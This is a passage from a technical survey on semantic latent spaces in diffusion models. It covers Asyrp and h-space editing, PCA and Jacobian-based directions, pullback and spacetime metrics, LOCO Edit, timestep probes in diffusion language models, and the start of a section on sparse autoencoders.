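In practice, the denoiser undoes much of the change because its predictions depend on the altered states. The effect can be calculated exactly for Gaussian data with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, for which the ideal denoiser is ε_t = s_t · y_t / (1 + s_t²). With many small steps, a constant shift δ in the predicted noise moves the image by −ln(2·s_T) · δ, or about −5.75δ, so a shift of 0.1 would move the output by more than half a standard deviation. About two-thirds of the effect builds up by the time sampling reaches timestep 513, where Asyrp stops editing a smile.

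Random shifts, by contrast, partly cancel one another. In the same Gaussian example, drawing a new shift with a standard deviation of 1 at each of 1000 steps would typically move the output by only 0.19. Kwon and colleagues tested their theorem by adding random noise to both terms, and the image hardly changed. If they drew new noise at each step, we should expect this result, and it is weak evidence about an edit that pushes towards a smile at every step.

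The asymmetric update contributes −s_t · δ at each step, instead of the symmetric update's −(s_t − s_{t−1}) · δ. This is about 100 times as large at the first of 1000 steps and about 5 times at the first of 40, so asymmetry amplifies the effect of δ. Unlike the symmetric contribution, the asymmetric one doesn't shrink as the steps get smaller, which helps explain why Kwon and colleagues multiply their shifts by 40/1000 when they move from 40 steps to 1000.

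Experiments agree with this reading. Haas and colleagues added Δh_t to both terms and still obtained edits, only weaker ones. Once they adjusted the strength, the results looked very similar to Asyrp's, and the denoiser had to run only once per step. Their default sampler was also stochastic, which reduces the cancellation because D_t is smaller. Manor and Michaeli (2024), in *Zero-Shot Unsupervised and Text-Based Audio Editing Using DDPM Inversion*, give a formula that covers both kinds of sampler. If a vector v shifts the predicted clean signal, and the shift carries through to both terms, the next state changes by c_t · v, where

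c_t = √α_{t−1} − √α_t · √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) / √(1 − α_t)

This factor is positive at every step, so repeated shifts along v reinforce one another. At the first of 1000 steps, it keeps about 1% of the asymmetric effect with DDIM and 2% with DDPM. Manor and Michaeli used such shifts to remove a singer from a recording and to vary a melody. The theorem is correct about a single small step but does not show that symmetric edits fail.

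### Four properties of h-space

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has four properties that make a GAN's latent space useful for editing. They tested each one mainly by comparing sample images.

*Homogeneity* means that the same shift has the same effect on different images. A Δh_t optimised to add a smile to one face also made other faces smile, whereas a shift optimised in the predicted noise distorted them. Averaging the h-space shifts for 20 images gave nearly the same edits as computing a shift for each image. This average is more like a GAN direction than the small network's output is, because it doesn't depend on the image being edited.

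*Linearity* means that a larger shift produces a proportionally larger change. Scaling the smile shift changed the expression gradually, and negative multiples reduced the smile even though training had never included them. Adding shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" combined their changes in the same face.

To test *robustness*, the researchers added random vectors as long as the smile shift. Adding them in h-space changed the images little and kept them realistic. Vectors three times as long changed the images in various ways but still kept them realistic. Adding random vectors to the predicted noise severely distorted the images. But small effects from random shifts are only weak evidence of a well-organised space, since most directions in h-space may do very little. Haas and colleagues found less robustness in their own face model, where large steps in random directions quickly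 degraded the image.

The fourth property, *consistency across timesteps*, matters most for the comparison with GANs. Kwon and colleagues averaged the shift over images and then over the whole editing interval, and added the resulting vector at every step. Edits to smiles and other attributes found in the training data looked almost the same as before, apart from slight differences in details such as hair. The match was worse for styles outside the training data. The distance between each step's shift and the average also grew as generation went on. The researchers describe h-space as only "roughly" consistent and recommend a separate shift for each step for the best quality.

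Other work suggests that directions are more stable in a middle range of timesteps. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that activation directions learned from noised images stay aligned over the middle and late steps. Park and colleagues directly compared directions across timesteps.

Kwon and colleagues also checked their choice of layer by training the same small network at other points in the U-Net. Shifts in the first six layers had almost no visible effect. The layers on either side of the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and later layers produced severe artefacts.

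#### The user study

Eighty people compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP on 40 sets of images. They chose the image with better quality, the one with the more natural attribute change, and the one they preferred overall.

| Images | Quality | Attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, attributes in the training data | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces, attributes outside the training data | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
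| Churches | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

*Share of choices in favour of Asyrp*

The largest win, for smiling and sad faces, calls for some caution because no official DiffusionCLIP models existed for those attributes, and Kwon and colleagues had to train those models themselves. The study shows that h-space edits can look good. Because it compared them with another diffusion editor, it doesn't show that they are as well disentangled as StyleGAN's.

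On automatic scores, Asyrp's smiling edits matched the text better than DiffusionCLIP's (0.921 against 0.813) but preserved the layout of the face slightly less well (89.0% against 91.4%). Kwon and colleagues argue that a smile ought to change the layout. A team that repeated the work reports similar edits in the code repository *asyrp extension* and confirms the linearity, but could not reproduce the text-matching scores. Its scores for the Neanderthal edit were 0.913 and 0.952 in two tests, well above the published 0.805, while both scores for tanned skin were below the published figure.

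### Finding directions without a text description

Asyrp needs a text prompt and a newly trained network for each edit. Haas and colleagues instead adapted three approaches from GAN research to a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces. The model's bottleneck is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers per denoising step.

#### PCA at every timestep

This approach follows GANSpace, with one extra step to handle time:

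1. Generate many images and save the bottleneck activations at every timestep.
2. Flatten each set of activations into one long vector, and run PCA separately for each timestep.
3. Join the first principal component from every timestep into one direction, the second components into another, and so on.
4. To edit an image, add the matching part of the chosen direction at each timestep, multiplied by a strength γ.

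The researchers found pose, gender, age and smile among the leading directions, while random directions of the same length had little effect. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the components it combines from different timesteps represent the same concept. PCA ranks components by variance, so two concepts could swap ranks between timesteps, and the sign of each component is arbitrary. Still, the results suggest that the strongest components in the face model are stable enough that this has little effect.

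*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports less favourable results from PCA at the bottleneck. The directions changed expression, rotation and age, but they also severely distorted the images or changed several attributes at once. Both accounts rely on selected images, so we cannot tell from them how often PCA gives a clean direction.

#### Singular vectors for one image

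PCA mostly found changes that affect the whole face. To find changes to smaller areas, Haas and colleagues looked for the directions in h_t that most affect the predicted noise for a single image. The same directions most affect the predicted clean image, because it is the predicted noise multiplied by a scale factor, plus a term that doesn't depend on h_t.

The Jacobian J from bottleneck to predicted noise has about 6.4 billion entries, so they used power iteration:

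1. Start with a few random vectors in h-space.
2. For each vector v, compute Jv, the rate at which the predicted noise changes along v.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose of J, using the same automatic differentiation that trains neural networks.
4. Make the new vectors perpendicular to one another and set their lengths to 1.
5. Repeat until they stop changing.

The resulting directions opened and closed eyes, moved the mouth and raised eyebrows. A user can also restrict the search to a chosen region by ignoring changes to the rest of the predicted noise. Although each direction came from a single face, it had a similar effect on other faces. The calculation gives a different set of directions at each timestep, but Haas and colleagues could apply a direction from one timestep at all of them.

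#### Labelled examples and projection

For named attributes, Haas and colleagues used classifiers to score generated faces for 40 attributes and for head pose. They took the faces with the highest and lowest scores, recorded their activations at every timestep, and averaged the differences:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

With DDIM inversion, the method also worked on photographs of 100 people and produced directions for happiness, sadness and surprise that transferred to generated faces.

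As in GANs, the raw directions mixed attributes. The remedy was InterFaceGAN's projection, which subtracts the overlap with the unwanted direction.

Haas and colleagues tested the correction on 100 random faces and repeated the experiment ten times. They used CLIP to measure how strongly each edit changed five attributes.

| Edit | Intended change, before | Largest side effect, before | Intended change, after | Largest side effect, after |
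|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | Gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | Glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | Age, 0.68 | 0.38 | Hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | Gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | Glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | Age, 0.58 | 0.39 | Smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | Gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | Smile, 0.13 |

Before the correction, the glasses direction changed apparent age more than twice as much as it changed glasses. Afterwards, each direction changed its intended attribute most. But ageing a face still tended to add glasses, and the glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Comparisons between the attributes' scores are rough because the attributes use different text prompts.

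### What the bottleneck leaves out

H-space encodes only part of an image. When Haas and colleagues replaced one image's h-space activations with another's, the original backgrounds remained, because the skip connections carry other information around the bottleneck.

Jeong, Kwon and Uh ran a similar test on inverted photographs in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*. Replacing the first photograph's activations with the second's produced the person from the second with the colours and background of the first, but the image was badly distorted. Adding the second's activations to the first's caused much less distortion.

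They traced the distortion to a mismatch between the bottleneck and the skip connections. Within one image, the overall size of the bottleneck activations was correlated with the size of the activations in the neighbouring skip connection, at roughly 0.3 or more and most strongly near the start of generation, but between different images the correlation was close to zero. The decoder was trained on matching inputs, and a swap gives it activations that do not match.

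Jeong and colleagues then built an editing method that blends in a moderate share of the second image's activations instead of swapping them in fully. The method rescales these activations before blending them and adjusts x_t accordingly. Fifty people judged which photograph each feature of the results came from.

| Feature | Attributed to the photograph that supplied the bottleneck activations |
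|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% |
| Jawline | 75% |
| Nose | 72% |
| Expression | 63% |
| Eyes | 56% |
| Make-up | 9% |
| Skin colour | 6% |
| Hair colour | 4% |

The bottleneck seems to hold shape and identity more than colour. However, the figures are for the full method, which adjusts x_t to preserve features of the other photograph. The division also depends on the data. The bottleneck held the rough shape of the building in a model of churches, and the layout of the room, including the position of the bed, in a model of bedrooms. The effect was less clear in Stable Diffusion.

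A swap can even have almost no effect. *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on removing haze from photographs, describes replacing a clean image's bottleneck activations with those of a hazy version of the same scene. The denoiser's output barely changed because the skip connections still carried the clean image. This fits the results for faces, since haze mainly affects colour and contrast while the objects stay the same.

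Unlike a direction in StyleGAN's w space, an h-space direction can control only what passes through the denoiser's bottleneck. This may be why Kwon and colleagues found that Asyrp seldom changes overall style or objects around the main subject.

### The same layer in a speech model

Testing the h-space methods on other data can show whether they work only because of some peculiarity of face images. *On the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion-Based Text-to-Speech Models* (Varshavsky-Hassid, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies them to Grad-TTS, which turns text and a speaker code into a spectrogram, a picture-like record of sound frequencies over time. The denoiser in Grad-TTS is also a U-Net, and the model generates speech in 10 steps.

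Averaging the difference between the activations of male and female voices reading the same text gave a male-to-female direction. Adding more of it to the activations steadily increased the share of voices that a classifier labelled female, across 50 texts and 247 speakers. A direction computed from the speaker codes could not turn male voices into female ones, even though the speaker code is an ordinary input to the model.

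Ten listeners agreed with the classifier, hearing the intended gender in 94% of the h-space edits and 76% of the speaker-code edits, compared with 82% for unedited speech. The h-space edits lowered the average naturalness rating from 3.95 to 3.59 out of 5, while the speaker-code edits scored 3.19.

PCA worked too. Positions along the first component correlated at 0.9 with the speaker's gender, and positions along the second correlated at 0.6 with both loudness and how free the voice was of noise. Editing along the first component changed the perceived gender in 88% of cases, with no significant loss of naturalness. Weaker shifts at later timesteps improved the sound.

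This is a useful replication because neither the data nor the attributes involve faces. But Varshavsky-Hassid and colleagues studied only one model and one collection of English audiobooks, in which gender was the only labelled attribute. They also had to compute a new direction for each text because the size of the activations varies with the length of the speech, whereas a StyleGAN direction can be reused across images.

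### Where the comparison with GANs breaks down

A GAN user changes one code and then runs the generator. In a diffusion model, each h_t depends on x_t, so the denoiser computes new activations at every step and the user has to add the shift again. *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion* (2023) gives Stable Diffusion's bottleneck size as 81,920 numbers per step, so a 50-step generation involves about 4.1 million numbers. Using one vector for all the steps would remove most of this complexity, but only for edits that are consistent across steps.

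There is also no simple way to draw a new point from h-space. A GAN's z follows a known Gaussian distribution, so researchers can tell when an edit has moved it too far, but the distribution of h_t is unknown. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, ran into this problem when they adapted a GAN method that learns directions automatically. The method applies an edit with a randomly chosen direction and strength, then trains a second network to identify both from the images before and after the edit. Directions with distinct effects are easier to identify, so training should favour them.

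For a GAN, keeping the directions at a suitable length is enough to keep the images realistic. This was not possible in h-space, and penalizing pixel changes did not solve the problem. On handwritten digits, the system learned to turn every image into a fixed, meaningless pattern. Zhang and colleagues had to add a GAN-style discriminator to keep the edited images realistic.

Iteration also made training harder. Each update had to pass back through every denoising step, which takes too much memory to do at once. Zhang and colleagues instead ran the generation once to save the intermediate states, then repeated the steps in reverse order to calculate the updates. Asyrp can avoid this by comparing the predicted clean image with the text at each step. When Zhang and colleagues tried that shortcut without a text goal, it failed, probably because different timesteps pulled the directions in different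 ways.

The grid adds another difficulty because a fixed vector in h-space specifies a separate change at each of the 64 locations. That works well for celebrity faces, where the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place. Haas and colleagues found that the directions from PCA and the Jacobian were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, where the layout varies. GAN directions also work best on aligned faces, so this weakness comes at least partly from the data. Most successful examples of h-space editing use faces, dogs or other narrow categories.

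*CASL* (2026) notes that strengthening an h-space edit often also changes the person's identity, the background or the lighting. It addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, trained on the same layer, that splits activations into a few learned features.

The most serious limit for current systems is that diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so researchers have to look elsewhere for a compact set of meaningful activations. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that designers could drop the U-Net because its built-in treatment of space was not crucial for image quality.

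*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) suggests that one may still exist. In the transformers it examines, a few channels account for most of the total size of the activations. The paper tests their role by disrupting them, grouping image locations according to their values, and moving them from one generation to another. It concludes that these channels are the main carriers of meaning. If so, a diffusion model can concentrate meaning in a small part of its activations without a narrow layer that forces it to.

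## Does a direction mean the same thing at every step and in every image?

A StyleGAN user can compute an age direction once and add it to any code. To match this, a direction in a diffusion model would have to keep its meaning across timesteps and images. Kwon and colleagues found that shifts in h-space roughly did so, but they judged this mostly by looking at edited faces. Later researchers measured it by finding the directions that most affect the denoiser and comparing them across timesteps and images. Most of this work uses a distance measure called the pullback metric.

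### The pullback metric

Equal steps in a latent space can have very unequal effects. A pullback metric measures a step by how far it moves a point in some other space, to which a function f maps the latent space. If J is the Jacobian of f at the starting point, a small step v has the length

‖v‖_pb = √(vᵀJᵀJv) = ‖Jv‖

Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, a and b, and f(a, b) = (a²/2, b). The Jacobian is [a 0; 0 1]. At the point (3, 0), a small step along a moves the output three times as far as an equal step along b. At (0.5, 0), a small step along a moves the output half as far as an equal step along b. So the direction with the largest effect is a at the first point and b at the second, even though f is the same function.

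The metric also changes which path is shortest. A straight line from (1, 0) to (3, 2) has its midpoint at (2, 1). The function sends the endpoints to (0.5, 0) and (4.5, 2), and the shortest route between those outputs passes through (2.5, 1), which is the output for (2.24, 1). The shortest path under the pullback metric, called a geodesic, therefore bends in the latent space.

### One edit at one timestep

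Park and colleagues treated x_t as the latent space and measured distances in h-space, because Kwon and colleagues' results suggested that ordinary straight-line distance works well there. The function f is then the first half of the U-Net, which turns x_t into the bottleneck activations h_t. Their method edits a photograph as follows:

1. Invert the photograph to x_T with DDIM, then denoise it again as far as a chosen timestep t.
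2. Use power iteration to find the leading right singular vectors, v_1, v_2 and so on, of the Jacobian from x_t to h_t. Each v_i moves h_t along a matching unit vector u_i.
3. Shift x_t once, using one of these vectors.
4. Finish the image with DDIM.

Adding v_i directly to x_t sometimes produced noisy images. Park and colleagues got cleaner results by running the denoiser with and without v_i and adding a multiple of the difference between its two outputs:

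new x_t = x_t + γ · [ε_t(x_t + v_i) − ε_t(x_t)]

They say that they do not yet understand why this works better.

The method uses no labels, so a person has to look at the results and name each direction. Some directions changed age, gender, species or texture. Random vectors of the same kind only degraded the images. But when the researchers projected a random vector onto the space spanned by the leading 50 directions, the projected vector produced a clean change, such as a new pose. The useful directions seem to occupy only a tiny part of the full space.

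Each set of directions belongs to one image at one timestep. To reuse a direction v on a second image, Park and colleagues first convert it into its counterpart u in h-space. They then project u onto the space spanned by the second image's leading directions and convert the result back into a shift of that image's x_t. This is a simplified form of parallel transport, a technique for moving a vector across a curved space while turning it as little as possible. If u makes an angle of 60 degrees with the space spanned by the second image's directions, the projection is only half as long as u and may no longer produce the same change.

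### How much the directions change

Park and colleagues first viewed the directions as images. Near t = T, the directions consist mostly of broad, blurry patterns, and at later steps they contain more fine detail. The edits changed similarly, with a shift at T altering age or species and a shift at 0.6T altering the colour of a nose or a facial expression. This matches the coarse-to-fine order in which a diffusion model forms an image.

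To compare whole sets of directions, they took the 50 leading vectors in h-space for each of two cases and computed the principal angles between the spaces that the vectors span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The distance between the spaces is

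D = √(θ_1² + θ_2² + … + θ_50²)

It is 0 for identical spaces and about 11.1 if all 50 angles are 90 degrees.

#### Between images

Averaged over pairs drawn from 15 samples, this distance was smallest at T and grew as generation went on. Similarly, a direction from one image had a consistent effect on others at T, but the results were unsatisfactory at 0.6T. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, 0.6T is timestep 600, where the noising formula multiplies the image by only about 0.16, so the directions diverge while the image is still mostly noise.

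We should expect much of the agreement between samples at T, where x_t is nearly pure noise and contains almost no information about the final image. An ideal denoiser then predicts roughly the average training image plus a small correction. This correction is nearly the same linear function of the noise for every sample, and its leading directions are the principal components of the training data. That would explain why the directions at T are both blurry and shared by many samples. However, this argument applies to the predicted clean image, and the bottleneck activations may not follow it exactly.

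Park and colleagues made a stronger claim in their earlier paper, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*. They compared the leading directions of 100 samples at T and always found close matches, far closer than between random vectors. Averaging the matching vectors gave "global" directions that rotated or aged different faces in the same way. But they cautioned against doing this at small t, where many directions have similar strength. Covering a fixed share of the total effect took about 25 directions at T and about 100 at 0.25T.

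The same paper measured how much the leading directions turn along a path from one face to another. It divided each path into short segments and added up the distances D between neighbouring points. Over 50 random pairs, the total averaged 10.29 for a straight line, 7.69 for spherical interpolation, and 5.98 for a path built from many small steps, with the direction transported to each new point before the next step. The choice of path can reduce the turning but does not remove it, so a long edit with a fixed vector will drift away from the local leading directions.

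#### Between timesteps

Park and colleagues next compared directions at different timesteps, using models with the same noise schedule and image size. The spaces at different timesteps were fairly similar in a model trained on celebrity faces but much less similar in one trained on ImageNet. When the researchers transported a vector between distant timesteps, the result looked quite different from the original.

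The ImageNet result seems to contradict Kwon and colleagues, who could use one averaged shift at every step. Dataset complexity may explain the difference. Kwon and colleagues tested mainly on faces, as did Haas and colleagues, who reused one timestep's direction at all the others. A denoiser for aligned portraits can use much the same features at every step. An ImageNet model has to distinguish a panda from a beach early on and then render either fur or sand, so it may need different features at different noise levels.

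Kwon and colleagues tested whether a single trained vector still worked, while Park and colleagues compared 50-dimensional spaces. Two such spaces can be far apart overall and still share the direction that produces a smile. A direction can also lie in both spaces but affect the image differently at the later step, because fewer denoising steps remain. Neither group asked people to name the same direction at several timesteps, which would test its meaning more directly. The ImageNet comparison also changes two things at once, because its photographs are more varied and less neatly aligned than the faces.

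### Prompts and sudden changes

In a text-to-image model, the leading directions also depend on the prompt. When Park and colleagues computed them in Stable Diffusion with the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made the picture more lion-like. They also computed directions for 50 captions from a collection of everyday photographs. Captions with similar meanings gave similar spaces of directions, especially early in generation. After about 0.7T, the spaces for different captions became more similar, which suggests that the prompt has less influence on the directions in later steps. The earlier paper's global directions for Stable Diffusion worked only within a single prompt.

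Some directions in Stable Diffusion changed the image abruptly as the researchers strengthened an edit. At t = T, where directions transferred best in the simpler models, edits to Stable Diffusion images were often drastic and unexpected, although landscapes without a main object responded well. In their first paper, Park and colleagues suggested that the space might be complicated by cross-attention or by classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the predicted noise. But they still reported abrupt changes when they sampled without guidance in the later paper, so guidance cannot be the whole explanation. A steep boundary between two kinds of image, like the one between the two clusters in the earlier example, would also cause a sudden change after a small step.

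The directions could also mix concepts. Adding a beard turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of bearded women in the training photographs. GAN directions have the same weakness, and it doesn't depend on timesteps.

### From one step to the whole path

All these measurements concern a single run of the denoiser. The effect of a change in x_T on the finished image depends on every step. Let J_t be the Jacobian of one sampler step, from x_t to x_{t−1}. For DDIM, differentiating the update gives

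J_t = √(α_{t−1}/α_t) · I + b_t · (∂ε_t/∂x_t), where b_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) − √(α_{t−1}(1 − α_t)/α_t)

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole path is the product

∂x_0/∂x_T = J_1 · J_2 · … · J_T

The Jacobian of the whole sampling process is the product of the Jacobians of its steps, and the directions it stretches most can differ from those that any single step stretches most. Suppose that sampling takes two steps in two dimensions. The first step has the Jacobian [2 0; 0 1], which stretches the horizontal direction most. The second has [2 1; 1 2], which stretches the diagonal at 45 degrees most. Their product is [4 1; 2 2], and the starting direction with the largest effect on the output lies at about 23 degrees. This mismatch does not arise for Gaussian data, because all the steps then share the same eigenvectors.

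The product also shows why the effect of a fixed vector can change over time. A small vector v added at timestep t changes the image by J_1 · J_2 · … · J_t · v. The same vector added later in sampling passes through fewer of these matrices. Each matrix also depends on the sampler's current state, so the vector passes through different matrices in different images.

*Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Hahm, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the Jacobian of the full path as intractable to work with during training. This Jacobian is a product with one factor for each step. Power iteration can avoid writing out the product, but every round has to pass forwards and backwards through all the steps, so 50 steps take roughly 50 times as much computation as one. A GAN's Jacobian is also a product, but each of its factors covers one layer, while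 each factor in a diffusion model's product covers an entire network.

Hahm and colleagues wanted a noise space in which equal steps have equal effects. They had found that in an ordinary model, a spherical path between two images of men could pass through an image of a woman. They added a training penalty at each timestep that encourages the map from x_t to the bottleneck h_t to preserve angles and scale all distances by the same factor. The whole sampling process would have this property if every step from x_t to x_{t−1} had it, but the penalty applies only to the map into the bottleneck. Meeting it at every timestep would therefore not guarantee that equal steps in the noise have equal effects on the image.

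### Time as part of the latent point

Even with the full Jacobian in hand, the usual pullback metric turns out to be a poor guide to a diffusion model's noise. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) proves that its geodesics ignore the structure of the data. The argument has three steps:

1. Under the pullback metric, the length of a path through the noise equals the length in pixel space of the corresponding path of images.
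2. The shortest path between two images in pixel space is a straight line.
3. An ideal deterministic sampler matches every array of pixels with exactly one noise array, so some path through the noise produces precisely that line.

A straight line between two photographs in pixel space is a cross-fade, so both pictures are visible at once halfway along. The shortest path through the noise therefore bends, as in the two-dimensional example, but the images it produces are no better than a cross-fade.

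A GAN avoids this failure because its code is much shorter than its image. The images that 512 numbers can produce form a thin surface in pixel space, and a cross-fade generally leaves that surface. The shortest path has to stay on the surface, so it passes through images that the GAN can make. Karczewski and colleagues attribute the failure in diffusion models to the noise and the image having the same number of dimensions. An invertible one-step generator with image-sized noise would fail in the same way, so the number of steps is not the cause.

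The proof does not overturn the single-step results. Park and colleagues measured distance in the bottleneck rather than in the finished image, and used the Jacobian to find directions, not shortest paths between photographs. In *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) still use the same type of metric at a fixed timestep to blend a face with an artistic style. They describe it as a local measure of distance, "not a global claim about the complete diffusion trajectory".

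Karczewski and colleagues propose a different metric, based on a stochastic sampler. Such a sampler can turn one state x_t into many images, some more probable than others. The Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure from statistics, measures a step by how much it changes these probabilities. At x_T, it gives nearly zero for every step, because a stochastic sampler's starting noise has almost no effect on the resulting image. They therefore use the pair (x_t, t) as the latent point and call the space of these pairs spacetime, which has one more dimension than the image.

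In this space, a path can move through noise levels as well as through images. The shortest path between two photographs adds just enough noise to erase what is specific to one, then removes noise to introduce what is specific to the other. Less similar photographs need noisier states in between. For a path of N points, the cost is approximately

E ≈ ((N − 1)/2) · Σ (η_{n+1} − η_n) · (μ_{n+1} − μ_n)

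Here η combines x_t with the noise level, and μ contains the expected clean image and its expected squared length:

η = (√α_t · x_t / (1 − α_t), −α_t / (2(1 − α_t)))

μ = (E[x_0 | x_t], E[‖x_0‖² | x_t])

A trained denoiser can estimate μ from a single state, so nobody has to run the sampler to measure a path.

The length of the shortest path gives a distance between images. This distance had almost no correlation (−7%) with a standard estimate of how different two images look to people, over 20 random pairs from each of ten ImageNet categories. It correlated more strongly (53%) with a measure of structural similarity. The method is also slow and becomes unstable when the endpoints are nearly free of noise. It did better on molecules, where it found transitions between two shapes of a small molecule with an average peak energy of 37.36, close to the lowest possible 36.42. The next best method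 averaged 42.54.

Spacetime puts all noise levels into one space and makes precise the idea that a diffusion code is incomplete without its timestep. It provides distances and paths in that space, but it doesn't identify directions for attributes such as age or pose.

### Moving along the data

Another approach asks which directions keep a noisy image close to plausible images. Suppose that all clean data lie on a horizontal line in two dimensions, with a variance of 9 along the line and 0 across it. At α_t = 0.5, a step of length 1 has these effects under an ideal denoiser:

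| Step in x_t | Change in the score | Change in the predicted clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Along the line | 0.2 | 1.27 |
| Across the line | 2 | 0 |

Moving x_t away from the line strengthens the pull back towards it, and the denoiser treats the whole displacement as noise. Moving x_t along the line barely changes the score but does change the predicted clean image. Meaningful edits should therefore follow directions in which the score changes little or, equivalently, in which the predicted clean image changes a lot. There is a method that starts from each description.

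#### A metric from the score

*Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) defines the length of a step as the change it causes in the score. The squared length of a step v is ‖J_s v‖², where J_s is the Jacobian of the score. Short paths under this metric run parallel to the data manifold, because steps perpendicular to it are long. Some earlier metrics instead favour regions where noisy data are most probable. These metrics tend to produce over-smoothed images, because the most probable images contain little fine texture.

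The researchers tested the metric on video. Each method generated the middle frame of three consecutive frames from the first and third, and they compared the result with the real frame. All the methods used Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Path between the frames | Natural scenes | People | Indoor and outdoor views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 12.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
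| Spherical | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Towards probable regions | 13.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Score-based metric | 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Blurring can lower this kind of error, which may be why straight lines beat spherical paths on two of the three sets. On a perceptual measure, spherical paths did better than straight lines. The score-based metric still came first on that measure, but its lead over the probability-based method was small for natural scenes and people.

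Saito and Matsubara compute these paths at one fixed timestep, 0.6T, and use DDIM for the rest. Their results show that x_t has usable structure at that noise level, where Park and colleagues had trouble transferring directions. But a path between two images changes everything that differs between them, and it may not help with editing a third.

#### LOCO Edit

The other method uses the predicted clean image, P_t. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computed the Jacobian of P_t with respect to x_t and counted the directions in x_t that noticeably change P_t. Between 0.2T and 0.7T, fewer than a tenth of the directions did. Near pure noise and near the clean image, almost all of them did. The pattern held for a U-Net trained on small photographs, for transformers trained on faces and on ImageNet, and for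 the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF, so the pattern does not depend on a bottleneck.

They also found that P_t responds almost linearly to changes in x_t. At 0.7T, the linear approximation stayed accurate for steps as long as 40 units. If P_t is linear over that range, doubling an edit doubles its effect, and two edits can be added together.

Chen and colleagues explain both findings with a simple model of the data, in which images lie in several perpendicular flat spaces with r dimensions in total. An ideal denoiser then projects x_t onto each space and takes a weighted average of the results, so its Jacobian has at most r directions with any effect. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the distance moved but shrinks as the noise increases, in proportion to α_t/(1 − α_t). Near pure noise, the leading directions span the same spaces for every image, which would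 help edits transfer between images. However, the model also predicts few effective directions near pure noise and near the clean image, where the measured number was high, a mismatch that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Their editing method, LOCO Edit, makes one change to x_t between 0.5T and 0.7T. A user marks a region, such as the eyes, and the method finds the directions that most affect P_t inside it. It then removes the part of the chosen direction v that would change the rest of the picture:

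v_new = v − V(Vᵀv)

The columns of V are the leading directions for everything outside the region. Five of them were enough for good results.

Human judges rated 91% of LOCO Edit's transfers to other images as successful, compared with 58% for Asyrp and 14% for Park and colleagues' method. A transfer counted as successful only if it changed the intended feature and left unrelated regions alone, which favours a method designed for local edits. Still, some directions do transfer in the middle of generation, where Park and colleagues' directions did not. Local changes may transfer between images more easily than the overall directions that dominate the bottleneck. As with h-space vectors, transfer should work best when the feature is in roughly the same place in both images.

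Chen and colleagues also show sample images in which directions work at timesteps other than the ones they came from. The changes were again finer at lower noise. Some concepts were hard to find without a prompt. For example, the direction for adding glasses had to be defined with text, and SeFa had failed on the same attribute in GANs.

### A signal of denoising progress

Activations can also change over time because the network keeps track of how far generation has gone. Image denoisers usually receive the timestep as an input, so we would expect to find traces of it in their activations. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same information in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which receive no timestep. These models start from a row of blank tokens and fill in more at each step.

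The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to use the activations at a single token to estimate the share of tokens already filled in. In every layer of LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variation in this share, and Dream showed similar trends. The activations at both blank and filled-in tokens contained this information. The researchers then averaged the activations at each of 100 levels of progress. Within a layer, these averages formed a smooth curve, and a single principal component typically captured more than 90% of their variation.

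To test whether the signal affects the output, Rulli and colleagues subtracted the average for the current level of progress and added the average for another level. Shifting late layers towards the end of generation made the models more confident in their predictions, and shifting them towards the start had the opposite effect. Random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the predictions about half as much. Later computation largely corrected shifts made in early layers, so the effect of an edit depended on where in the network it was made as well as on its direction.

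If image models behave similarly, part of the difference between their activations at two timesteps reflects how far denoising has progressed rather than what the image contains. A researcher who compares activations from different timesteps could mistake this part for a change in a concept. Haas and colleagues found their smile direction by subtracting the activations of two images at the same timestep, which cancels any part that depends on progress alone.

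## Can sparse autoencoders follow a concept across the steps?

The methods covered so far look for individual directions, and a direction that works at one timestep may not match the concept at another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool from research on language models, is a network that learns a large dictionary of vectors, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. If one feature represented dogs at every timestep, a researcher could follow "dog" from the first step to the last. Whether this is possible depends on how the SAE handles time, and researchers have tried several designs.

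### More features than dimensions

Let h be the activation at one location in the image, such as one of the 64 vectors of 1280 numbers at Stable Diffusion's bottleneck. A common type of SAE computes

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (h − b)))

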